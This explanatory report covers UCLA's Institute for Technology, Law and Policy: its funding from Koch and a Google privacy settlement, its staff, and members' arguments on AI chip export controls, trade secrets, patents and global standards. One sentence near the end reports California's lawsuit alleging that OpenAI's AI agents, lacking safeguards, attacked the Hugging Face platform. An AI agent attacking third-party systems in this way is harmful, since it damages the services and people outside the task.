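# The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy and its work on AI governance

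## What is the institute, who pays for it and who runs it?

The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy (ITLP) is a joint institute of the School of Law and the Samueli School of Engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. The schools launched it in January 2020. Its staff and affiliated professors study how law should treat new technologies, teach law and engineering students, hold conferences, and occasionally send comments to agencies or briefs to courts. Much of this work concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use AI.

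Many universities have similar centers, and those at Harvard, Yale and Georgetown are older. They are easily confused with other kinds of organization. The staff of an advocacy group such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaign for the group's positions, whereas professors at a law institute keep their own views, which often conflict. The professors also brief legislators and testify at hearings, but unlike a government's own advisers, they choose their own questions, and no official has to listen to them. A technical AI safety laboratory works on the models themselves, to find out whether they pursue the goals people intend and how to make them do so (the problem of AI alignment), while the institute mostly studies the rules that govern the models.

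The institute's *Annual Report 2023-24* includes engineering research, such as a project by the computer scientist Nanyun Peng on detecting "hallucinations", the unfounded statements that language models generate. It also includes a brief supporting a First Amendment challenge to the federal rules against breaking copy protection, which is close to advocacy.

It is hard to say what the institute as a body thinks, because most of the publications listed in the same report are by individual members, who speak for themselves. Only two of the 26 entries, that brief and a set of comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, appear under the heading "ITLP research". The other 24 are articles, book chapters and opinion pieces. Even the brief is a mixed case, since the institute submitted it but individual professors signed it. A filing, project, course or event counts as institute work if the institute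 ran or signed it as a body, while a member's article or testimony is that scholar's own work, even when the institute puts it in an annual report.

### The founding

UCLA announced the institute on January 16, 2020. UCLA Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020) says the institute was to examine advances in artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, robotics and digital media and "identify the benefits and risks they represent". The first co-directors were John Villasenor, a professor of electrical engineering who also teaches law, public policy and management, and Richard Re, a law professor and former Supreme Court clerk.

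The institute's early plans focused heavily on criminal justice. Its first symposium, "Algorithmic Criminal Justice?", held on January 24, covered the use of algorithms by police and courts, including ways to find and reduce bias in them. *New institute explores implications of modern technology on public policy* (Oruganti, 2020), an article in UCLA's student newspaper, described the founders' plans. Re wanted to examine whether judges who rely on algorithms hand down fair sentences. Bill Kisliuk, who ran communications for the law school, said that crime-mapping software could drive profiling if it sends officers to neighborhoods where most residents belong to one ethnic group. He also said that members would investigate particular algorithms and publish suggestions for the judicial system. The institute reported no such investigations in its research for 2023–24 and 2024–25.

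When the institute was founded, UCLA's law school already had AI PULSE, a project on artificial intelligence, and Re was co-directing the school's Program on Understanding Law, Science & Evidence (PULSE). UCLA Law's *At the Intersection of Emerging Tech and Public Policy* presents AI PULSE and a similar project on climate engineering as existing alongside the new institute, and neither became part of it. The institute stood out because a second school co-founded it and because it had much more money than a new academic center usually has.

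The institute's stated purpose has become more specific since 2020, when it aimed to identify benefits and risks. By 2024 it described its work as helping to ensure that technologies are developed and regulated in "socially beneficial, equitable, and accountable ways", which is still vague enough for its members to disagree about almost any bill.

### The money

The founding grant was $10.25 million over five years. UCLA Law named four donors: the Charles Koch Foundation, the Anthony & Jeanne Pritzker Family Foundation, the Troesh Family Foundation and the philanthropist Brad Jones. The Koch foundation, through which the industrialist Charles Koch makes grants, gave $4 million, about 39 percent of the total, according to its *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020). So the other three gave $6.25 million between them, though UCLA did not give a breakdown in its announcement.

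The founding grant was due to run out in January 2025, five years after the launch, and there is no public account of what replaced it. The institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* covers that period but contains no budget and does not mention a successor to the grant. The only sum it gives is $28,000, which seven law firms (among them Kirkland & Ellis, White & Case and Wilson Sonsini) paid to sponsor a careers day in February 2025. That is about 1.4 percent of the founding grant's annual average of a little over $2 million, and too little to pay for the institute's staff.

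Few details of the institute's other income are public. In 2023–24 it won a National Science Foundation grant to build machine-learning tools that check whether companies comply with privacy law, but it did not report the amount. Several law firms and the Chinese technology company Alibaba sponsored a copyright symposium that the institute hosted in March 2024. Fundraising is also part of the institute's junior jobs. The UCLA Samueli School of Engineering advertised a two-year policy fellowship, with a target start in January 2025, whose duties included developing "new research and funding proposals".

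The largest sum the institute stands to receive comes indirectly from Google. Users sued the company for storing their locations after they had turned off a setting called "Location History", and Google agreed to pay $62 million without admitting liability. The class included about 247.7 million people, so an equal split would have given each of them less than 25 cents. The two sides instead proposed to pay the lawyers and give the rest to 21 organizations that work on privacy, an arrangement known as cy pres. The institute's share is $1 million, or 2.34 percent of the remaining $42.64 million, under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval* (2024). Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Georgetown's privacy center are each due the same amount.

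The institute wrote in its 2023–24 report that it "stands to receive" this money, but there is no public sign that it has received it. The order makes payment due within 60 days of the settlement's "Effective Date", which in class actions normally falls after all appeals have ended. Three class members appealed, and a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld the settlement in *In re Google Location History Litigation* on August 26, 2026.

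The judges disagreed about whether the money could have gone to the users. Judge Richard Clifton, for the majority, reasoned that the payments would be tiny, that Google's records could not show who belonged to the class, and that handling claims would use money that could otherwise protect privacy. Judge Danielle Forrest replied in dissent that few people would file claims, so those who did would get more than 25 cents, and that claimants could swear to their own eligibility. The Daily Journal's *Dissent warns Google privacy settlement stretches cy pres too far* (2026) reported that estimates of the cost of handling claims ran from $1.9 million if 1 percent of the class filed to $8.2 million if 7 percent did. Forrest pointed out that even the higher figure would leave more than $30 million for users.

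The objectors named nine recipients as too remote from the case or too ideological, and the institute was not among them. But it and every other recipient could still lose their awards if the objectors win their main argument, that the money should go to users first. Their lawyer, Theodore Frank, said five days after the ruling that he would take the case to the Supreme Court, according to the Daily Journal's *Google privacy settlement objector plans Supreme Court appeal* (2026). The institute has probably not received its $1 million yet, though that is an inference from the timetable.

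### The people

Re's time as co-director was short. By the fall of 2020, UCLA Law Magazine's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020), a reworked version of the January announcement, named only Villasenor, as "director". Mark McKenna, a law professor who writes mainly on trademarks and design, was faculty co-director with Villasenor by the 2023–24 academic year, and the two still shared the role in December 2026. Villasenor, who has argued against several US limits on AI chip exports, is therefore the only person who has helped lead the institute since it was founded.

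The executive director is a separate post. Michael Karanicolas, the first to hold it, left in 2025, and Julia Powles succeeded him that July. She came from the University of Western Australia, where she was founding director of the Tech & Policy Lab, and had earlier worked at Cambridge, New York University, the *Guardian* and the World Intellectual Property Organization. She also took on the technology policy side of DataX, UCLA's campus-wide data science initiative. Powles spoke on her appointment of carving out a "Southern Californian counterweight in tech policy", which is more combative than anything in the founding announcement.

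The working group is small. On its website at the start of December 2026, the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy lists nine people in its core team, counting Powles and the two co-directors. Several of the others run projects of their own:

- Melodi Dinçer directs the Digital Likeness Initiative. A digital likeness, or digital replica, is a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or appearance.
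- Shazeda Ahmed directs an AI research project called think/nav.
- Kate Sim, a visiting scholar, directs a program on children's online safety and privacy.

A fellow, a legal and policy analyst and a program coordinator make up the rest. The institute also has affiliated professors from both schools, including nine from engineering and computer science. These professors have their main jobs elsewhere in the university, so their number is a poor guide to how much work the institute can take on.

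The institute also has 17 affiliates, most of them practitioners. Two are federal appeals judges, Raymond Chen of the Federal Circuit and M. Margaret McKeown of the Ninth Circuit. Megan McMillin of Harvey and Kyle Poe of Legora work for companies that sell AI tools to lawyers. The law firms Gibson Dunn and Crowell & Moring each have a partner on the list. Ashkan Soltani, who used to run California's privacy agency, and Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press come from the other side of many technology disputes. The website gives the affiliates' job titles but not what they do for the institute or whether anyone pays them for it.

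The law school moved closer to the same industry in September 2026, when it announced the UCLA Tech Law Network. UCLA Law's *UCLA Tech Law Network is founded* describes the network as an alliance of law firms, legal technology and content companies, and practitioners, meant to connect the school with "leaders in law and innovation" across Southern California. The network belongs to the law school as a whole, so membership does not make a firm a backer of the institute. But similar firms already sponsor the institute's events and employ some of its affiliates.

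### Independence from donors and industry

The most prominent complaint has been about the Koch money. In *Protect UCLA from the Koch Network!*, UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against the foundation's gifts to universities, cites the $4 million and alleges that the foundation has a history of using donations to buy influence over hiring, curriculum and research. The allegation concerns the foundation's conduct across the country, and it would take evidence from UCLA to show that the same thing happened there.

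The contract would be the best evidence. The Charles Koch Foundation says in *Major Grant Agreements* that it publishes all its major multi-year agreements with universities, and it linked to UCLA's when it announced the grant. By August 2026, the list included dozens of other universities but not UCLA. Law Insider's *Grant Agreement* (2020) reproduces the contract's opening paragraph, which identifies the parties, the October 2019 start date and the plan to raise $10.25 million from several donors, but doesn't cover who controls hiring or research.

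The Charles Koch Foundation's standard template, *Grant Agreement* (2021), begins with a section on academic freedom, and UCLA's contract may well contain something similar. But the template dates from about eighteen months after UCLA's agreement took effect, so it isn't proof of what UCLA signed.

The institute's output is evidence against donors dictating its conclusions, though it doesn't rule out donor influence on which people and topics got support. In the spring of 2025, students in its Information Policy Lab, a practical course in which they do policy work for outside organizations, drafted a model bill to ban automated systems from setting workers' pay. A free-market foundation would be unlikely to commission such a bill. Villasenor's writing against export controls would suit such a donor better, but it is weak evidence of interference, because a donor who already likes a scholar's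 views has no need to interfere with them.

The Google money would come with a stronger public safeguard than any of the institute's other funding. Recipients must spend it on data privacy and report to the court every six months on how they have used it, and the lawyers for the class must post those reports online. The selection of recipients is the weak point, because Google was one of the parties that proposed them. The objectors' lawyers complain in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *In re Google Location History Litigation* that many of the groups already had ties to Google or to the lawyers for the class, though they do not single out UCLA's institute. Two of the institute's affiliates also have connections to the case. McKeown sits on the court that heard the appeal, although she was not on the panel, and Benavidez's employer is due $2 million from the same fund. Neither fact suggests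 anything improper.

Industry ties are harder to assess than the founding gifts because less about them is documented. Harvey and Legora have a direct commercial interest in how courts and bar associations regulate lawyers' use of AI, and the institute has held workshops on that subject. Neither its list of affiliates nor its 2024–25 report contains a rule on when an affiliate should step back from a topic or what a sponsor may ask for. The institute could answer most of these questions with very little effort by publishing such a rule, the full Koch agreement and a yearly statement of income.

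## What does the founder, John Villasenor, argue about AI policy?

John Villasenor, founding co-director of the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy, worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before joining UCLA. He also holds fellowships at the think tanks Brookings and Hoover, according to UCLA Luskin, the university's public affairs school. He speaks for himself in his writing and testimony, though the institute lists several of his Brookings commentaries among its scholars' publications.

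Villasenor generally wants the government to let AI develop quickly and to write new rules only for harms that existing law misses. He therefore opposes broad export controls and disclosure rules. His views on patents and trade secrets are harder to classify, because he also wants to limit what companies can claim in those areas.

### Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted the export to China of the most advanced AI chips. In a commentary for Brookings, *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024), Villasenor accepted that the United States has good reason to keep rivals from using its AI for military ends. He objected to widening the controls, and his reasoning went roughly like this:

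1. A company doesn't need to own a chip to use it. Chinese firms can rent computing power through the cloud, so a ban on shipping chips leaks.
2. Congress will therefore want to control cloud access, or AI systems themselves. One bill, which a House committee had backed by 43 votes to 3, defined the systems so loosely that it could cover most advanced AI.
3. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.
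4. Foreign nationals made up 74 percent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72 percent in computer and information sciences, according to a 2021 report he cites.
5. Universities would therefore have to cut back their AI research or shut many of their students out of it.

Villasenor's argument is weakest where he infers a sweeping rule from a loose definition. He concedes that the Commerce Department would weigh the costs and might not use all the power it was given. The 74 percent also includes students from every foreign country, so a rule aimed at China would affect only some of them. Still, the worry about controlling AI systems was plausible. In 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* presents the case as an example of the old choice between controlling too little and controlling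 too much. In a law review article, Cremean (2026) argues, much as Villasenor did, that AI export controls must be narrowly written.

The Biden administration went the other way in its last week, in January 2025, when it issued the "AI diffusion rule". The aim was to stop China from getting American technology through third countries, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). The rule sorted the world into three groups:

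- The United States and 18 allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions.
- About two dozen places, including China, Russia and Iran, stayed almost completely cut off.
- About 150 other countries faced caps. An approved company from the top group could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there.

In *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), Villasenor argues that the rule's caps would shrink the market for American chips, leaving American companies with less money to invest in the next generation. A company could use up 21 of its 25 percent in three large countries, so most of the 150 countries might get very little. He says countries with money and engineers, among them Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, would then build supply chains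 that exclude the United States and are probably more closely tied to China. He writes of "sales caps", but the text he quotes limits where a company may place computing power it owns, which seems closer to a limit on building data centers abroad than on selling chips.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, described the rule's aims more sympathetically. The rule's designers, it wrote, wanted to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and a few close allies, leave most ordinary trade alone, and use chips as leverage over countries that might side with either the United States or China. It recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better and doing more against smuggling. That is probably the best reply to Villasenor, since it accepts much of his complaint about partners without giving up the leverage. The claim that customers would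 turn to China was also doubtful in the short term. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* put Huawei at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and so unable to replace it soon, though it too raised concerns about how the middle countries would respond in the long run.

The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, a day before companies had to comply, according to The Digital Insider's *US slams brakes on AI Diffusion Rule, hardens chip export curbs*. Officials criticized its burden on companies and damage to foreign relations, much as Villasenor had, but announced tougher measures on chip exports at the same time.

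### Does scarcity help China?

Six days after his piece on the diffusion rule, Villasenor published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released models that performed close to the best American ones and had reported training one of them for $5.6 million. Villasenor concluded that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. He reasoned that engineers with few chips have to find more efficient ways to train a model than engineers with plenty. He considered it inevitable that China would one day make leading chips of its own, and argued that it would then have both the methods and the computing power. He made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate.

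Brookings noted under the piece that its general donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies run the kind of data centers that the diffusion rule restricted, though Brookings says donations do not influence its authors.

This argument that a chip shortage makes Chinese engineers better fits badly with his prediction a week earlier that a shortage would stifle AI in the middle group of countries. Both could be true if China can respond to scarcity and most other countries can't, but then China's success is due in large part to its own money and talent. He also says that Chinese companies get around the controls through smuggling and remote access, and the more they do so, the weaker scarcity becomes as an explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency.

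RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), first published in The Wire China, drew the opposite conclusion from the same models. It argues that DeepSeek exploited gaps in the controls, including smuggling and legal sales of chips that matched American performance despite the 2022 rules, and that the government should close those gaps. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, added that Chinese founders name the controls, ahead of money or engineers, as the main limit on their work, and called computing power China's "binding constraint" (FDD 2025). Gregory Allen, in testimony to Congress, traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, the investment firm it grew out of, whose business already involved making computers run faster. If he is right, DeepSeek might have been efficient even without the controls.

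The clearest shift in Villasenor's writing on AI concerns chip export controls. In 2024 he opposed widening them, and by August 2025 he wanted to loosen them. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that Nvidia and AMD should be free to sell China "highly capable (though not the most capable) chips". He argued that every sale they lose gives Huawei more reason to invest in its own chips. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and if its AI chips catch up, customers there may buy the whole system from it.

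US policy has moved in the same direction. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes how the Trump administration began allowing chip sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Critics fear that American companies will be paying for their own replacements.

Evidence from late 2026 supports part of Villasenor's case. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, so the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. The gap in computing power looks much larger. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest,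 SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

Chinese companies seem to get a lot out of limited computing power, as Villasenor said they would. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's gains to better memory management and synthetic data, while accepting that the controls limit China's computing resources. But his stronger claim, that the controls speed up China's progress, is unproven. Nobody knows how good the Chinese models would be if the same engineers had had the restricted chips. A gap of only three months despite the shortage could just as well mean that the controls are holding back a country that would otherwise be level or ahead.

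His forecast about Chinese chips is partly coming true. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). However, serving users is generally less demanding than training a new model, and Villasenor acknowledges that Huawei was investing in AI chips before the latest restrictions.

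### A right to compute

Export controls limit computing abroad, but a government could also limit it at home, for instance by banning the training of AI models above a certain size. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause on the largest models. Six months later, in *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* (September 2023), Villasenor asked whether the Constitution would allow such limits.

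He begins with the rule that "speech" includes painting, music and other expression, and notes that at least two federal appeals courts have extended protection to computer code. A law about how driverless cars drive raises no free speech problem, because it regulates what the code does when it runs. But people use generative AI to make text, pictures and music, so a cap on large models would restrict what they can make, and the First Amendment might limit such a cap. Defenders of the cap would answer that it targets computation and affects artists only incidentally. Villasenor presents both arguments in the Scientific American article and doesn't choose between them.

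One of his own examples supports the government's side. He explains that a city may limit the volume of all outdoor amplified music, but not of a single genre. A cap that applied to every large model, whatever its purpose, looks a lot like that volume limit. So even if the First Amendment applies to the cap, the government could still win.

The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes that AI output is protected speech. He argues that an AI system's answer to a question is neither the user's speech nor the developer's, just as a child's words are not the parents'. He would still give AI some of the weaker protection that covers loudspeakers and other tools for speaking or listening. Barthold (2026) takes the opposing side in *AI + 1A*, relying on the public's right to receive information and on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision about how social media platforms select content.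 He argues that AI companies make similar editorial choices when they pick training data and set guardrails. Even if he is right, a limit on the size of a training run leaves companies free to make those choices on a smaller scale. No court seems to have ruled on such a limit.

State legislators have moved faster than the courts. A Montana law now lets the state restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only where the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. That is the hardest test in American constitutional law, and much harder than the one a content-neutral rule would normally face under the First Amendment. According to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, by October 2025 Ohio had a similar bill, New Hampshire was considering a constitutional amendment, and the American Legislative Exchange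 Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, had adopted a model version. The campaign site Right to Compute lists Villasenor's article among its resources, although he only asked the question that legislators have answered with these laws. A state law can't bind Congress, so it would be no defense against a national cap.

### Trade secrets and disclosure

In May 2025 Villasenor testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee on trade secrets and AI, and Brookings published a summary of his testimony, *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership* (2025). A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For an AI company, this can include source code, the choice of training data and lessons from testing. Even companies that call their models "open" usually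 keep some of this secret.

Villasenor argues against broad reporting rules on security grounds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have required companies to tell the government how they protect the weights of certain large models and where their big computing clusters are. Villasenor (2025) told the subcommittee that foreign hackers would have targeted the database holding this information, and he pointed to the theft of 21.5 million people's records from a federal agency a decade earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The danger is real, but Villasenor doesn't weigh it against the risk that, without such reports, the government may not learn that a company is guarding its models badly until someone has stolen them.

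He also opposes making companies disclose the details of a system before anyone has found a fault in it. He would rather rely on existing law, and gives the example of a bank whose AI system discriminates in home loans, which the Fair Housing Act already forbids. But a rejected applicant can't examine the bank's system. Villasenor says companies should not use trade secrets to escape liability, and that courts can let experts examine a secret system under a protective order. Such an order only helps a person who already knows enough to sue.

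Villasenor's position rests on his view that AI is not an existential threat to humanity, as he told the subcommittee. He compared slowing AI to slowing the internet in the mid-1990s, when the drawbacks would have far outweighed the benefits. The comparison won't persuade people who fear a catastrophe, because they don't expect AI's worst outcomes to resemble the internet's. In September 2026, Brookings published Klein, Kerry and colleagues' *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), which lists Villasenor among its 19 authors.

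His most original point about trade secrets is that a company can own an algorithm its AI system developed even if no employee knows how it works. He makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, a 2024 law review article that he drew on for the testimony. Suppose an employee tells the system to print a description of the algorithm, quits without reading it, and uses it to start a rival company. He says it would be absurd if the first company had no claim. The statute requires that other people not know the secret, but does not address whether the owner must know it. Practitioners have taken up this reading, for example in Mondaq's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Trade Secret?*.

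Winning in court is harder, because a plaintiff has to describe the secret in some detail. In the hypothetical, the system prints a readable description, but getting one from a large neural network may be the hardest part of the case.

### When AI can work out the secret

The federal definition also requires that the information not be "readily ascertainable through proper means" by someone who could profit from it. Villasenor presented a paper on this phrase to the institute's research group in 2025–26. The schedule in the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *ITLP Research Group* lists it as "Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and 'Readily Ascertainable by Proper Means'", without an abstract.

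Law360 describes a good test case in which an AI system can produce a secret soft drink formula from inputs that are not secret. A competitor might enter the ingredients label, the nutrition figures and some published food chemistry, and get the formula the same afternoon for a few dollars. The competitor would probably have done nothing wrong. US law allows people to work out a secret for themselves or take apart a product they bought, as Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains.

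A bigger problem for the owner than one competitor is that the formula may no longer be a trade secret if anyone in the business could get it this easily. A former employee who copied it from the company safe could then argue that there was no trade secret to steal. The strength of that defense would depend on the facts. If the AI system produced two hundred plausible recipes and someone had to mix and taste them all, the formula would hardly be "readily" ascertainable. The date should matter too, since it would be odd to excuse a theft in 2015 because of software released in 2026.

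Lawyers disagree about how far AI will weaken trade secret protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) quotes attorneys who expect whole categories of secrets to lose protection, and *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* says customer lists are likely to be one of them. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend expects the law to keep protecting valuable confidential information much as before. Israel Desks (2025) suggests that courts may keep protecting information that only advanced technology can reach, and cites a case in which a court held that using a bot to collect an otherwise unmanageable amount of data could be improper. But that bot was taking another company's data, while the soft drink competitor only reasoned from public facts, so the owner of the formula would probably lose if the method were cheap, reliable and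 widely available.

Villasenor's patent writing hints at how he might approach the question. An invention can't be patented if it would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. He has argued against raising that standard whenever a better AI search tool appears, because at first only a few people can afford the best tools. By the same reasoning, the formula would be protected while only a few companies had the necessary AI system, but not once everyone had it.

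### Preemptive prior art

An inventor can't patent something the public already has. Patent lawyers call the earlier material "prior art", and a single published description can be enough to block a patent. In *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* (2024), Villasenor considers what happens when a machine can publish millions of such descriptions at almost no cost. The website allpriorart.com has tried this since at least 2016 by recombining the language of existing patents, though its creators admit that most results are nonsense.

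Some people might do this because they dislike patents. A company could also do it to get patents for itself, since US law gives inventors a year to file after they publish their own idea. The company would have an AI system fill a huge online database with possible inventions in its field, which might stop everyone else from patenting them. It would then search the database for anything valuable and file its own applications before the year ran out, even though none of its employees had thought of those inventions when it published them.

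Villasenor argues that the courts can prevent this without a new statute. Under a 2016 appeals court decision, *Blue Calypso v. Groupon*, an online document counts as a "printed publication" if people in the field could find it through a search engine or if it appeared in a prominent forum. A paragraph in a vast collection of machine-generated text meets neither condition, he says, because nobody would know what to search for and no expert would use the site to learn anything. He also argues more broadly that prior art should have some connection to human understanding.

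Villasenor himself raises the serious objection that the owner of the database could publish a list of searches that find each entry, since the court in *Blue Calypso* referred to "any combination of search words". Better search tools will also make buried text easier to find. His broader principle would also exclude useful designs along with nonsense, a problem that has grown as AI has improved. If an AI system publishes a correct and usable design that nobody reads, his rule would let someone patent it later, and the public would pay for a monopoly on something already available for free. The patent scholar Dennis Crouch (2024) points to the requirement that prior art be clear and enable a reader to make the invention. That requirement could achieve much of what Villasenor's rule would, because it would exclude nonsense without depending on whether a human had understood it.

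The article also covers people who flood the patent office with AI-written applications, which the fees encourage. In April 2024, a small company paid $456 to file one 200-page provisional application (a placeholder that holds the inventor's date for a year) but only $240 to file the same pages as two applications. At that rate, five hundred 100-page applications would cost $60,000, and the company could pick out the promising ones eleven months later. Villasenor proposes capping how many provisional applications a full application can rely on, or changing the fees. He does not object to inventors using AI as a tool. Villasenor (2023) told senators that inventions made this way should be patentable, with a person named as the inventor, and that machine-written descriptions no human has understood should not block anyone's patent.

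## What do the institute's other scholars argue about AI?

Villasenor worries mainly that governments will regulate AI too heavily. Several of his colleagues, speaking for themselves and not for the institute, worry more that people lack protection. Michael Karanicolas, the former executive director, objects that a few powers write the rules for everyone. Andrew Selbst, a UCLA law professor who helps run the institute's research group, wants an existing agency to police biased AI. Julia Powles, the current executive director, thinks governments have failed to apply ordinary safeguards. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on the core team, studies how ideas about AI safety came to influence policy.

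### Karanicolas on who writes the standards

In *Challenging Minority Rule*, a 2024 essay from his time running the institute, Karanicolas argues that the United States, the European Union and China are in the best position to set the world's standards for AI. The essay's keywords include "Brussels Effect" and "California Effect", two terms for how such standards spread. A company that sells everywhere often finds it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules than to make a different product for each market. A rule made in Brussels can therefore determine what a user in Nairobi gets, even though people in Nairobi had no say in it.

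Karanicolas approves of the attempt to write binding rules, but he objects that the three powers represent "a relatively homogenous set of global interests" and leave out the Global South, which he calls the Majority World. He argues that its people should be an essential part of the standard-setting process.

Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 through 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and only 7 percent came from Latin America and Africa, which have about a quarter of the world's people. The count probably understates the gap because it gives a minor guideline the same weight as a major European law.

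The word "homogenous" is harder to defend, because theglobal.blog's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) counts three or four competing models of AI governance, including one that makes access to technology depend on political alignment with Washington and a Chinese one meant to appeal to the Global South. Karanicolas could answer that an African government would still be choosing among other people's rules. The model closest to his own is the one the United Nations favors, which would be accountable to all states.

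Some critics accept that powerful countries export their rules but think the harm comes from the rules themselves. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the EU's influence "regulatory imperialism" that shows little regard for innovation elsewhere. On that view, a poor country would benefit much more from being free of the rules than from having a seat on the committee that writes them.

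In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, a companion essay in the same journal, Solow-Niederman (2023) raises a problem for any reform of this kind. Standards are useful partly because people treat them as a single best formula that works anywhere, so admitting that they reflect political choices may make them less useful. But the choices exist either way, and keeping quiet about them mainly helps the people who already make them.

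Events since 2024 suggest that Karanicolas's remedy is easier to adopt in form than in substance. The 2026 AI summit in India produced a declaration endorsed by more than 80 countries and gave researchers and civil society groups from the Majority World more ways to take part. But Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* finds that this has not yet given them real influence over decisions. The Majority World also doesn't have a single view. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* points out that the BRICS countries, a bloc that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, deliberately regulate AI differently, and predicts that they will bargain together rather than agree on common rules.

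Karanicolas also worked on American policy. In 2023–24 he testified on government uses of AI at a joint hearing in the California Senate, according to the institute. California's S.B. 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, instead imposes transparency duties on developers of the most advanced models and creates a consortium, CalCompute, to promote ethical AI development.

In February 2024 he argued in Scientific American that tougher AI policies could protect Taylor Swift "and everyone else" from deepfakes. State legislators have since taken up the issue. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) cites a 2025 Arizona bill to criminalize impersonation by deepfake and an Arkansas bill to add penalties for sexual deepfakes. More than half the states now have some kind of AI law. Legislators introduced around 1,400 AI bills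 in the first half of 2026 alone, though according to EPIC more than 80 percent of such bills fail to pass.

The institute also lists a March 2024 Wall Street Journal piece under his name, "The AI Industry is Steaming Toward a Legal Iceberg". The headline's prediction of legal trouble has held up. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had allowed its AI agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

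### Selbst on biased AI as an unfair business practice

American discrimination laws apply to particular decisions by particular kinds of organization. Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and unions, while other statutes cover lenders and landlords. In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Selbst and Solon Barocas, who works at Microsoft, argue that a lot of biased AI falls outside these categories. They want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to deal with it under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

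The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of a phone whose facial recognition works worse for some demographic groups. The main civil rights statutes don't cover this because the phone's maker hasn't denied anyone a job, a loan or a home. They may also not cover a company that sells hiring tests, because it isn't the employer. The article proposes that the FTC take action against both companies, and against products that help others discriminate.

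The FTC also has practical advantages over a private plaintiff. It doesn't have to assemble a class or find a victim with a concrete injury, since a likely injury is enough. Unlike the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), it can also write rules for private companies and bring cases against them before its own tribunal.

A practice is unfair, as Selbst and Barocas set out the test, if it meets three conditions:

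1. It is likely to cause consumers substantial injury.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers don't outweigh the injury.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every one rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday in 2023, and the company has disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

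If Mobley can prove that the software gives lower scores to people like him, they have lost a fair chance at a job, which is a substantial injury. But Workday's customers are employers, so the FTC would first have to treat job applicants as consumers. The second condition is easy to meet, because applicants can't choose an employer's software or see how it scored them.

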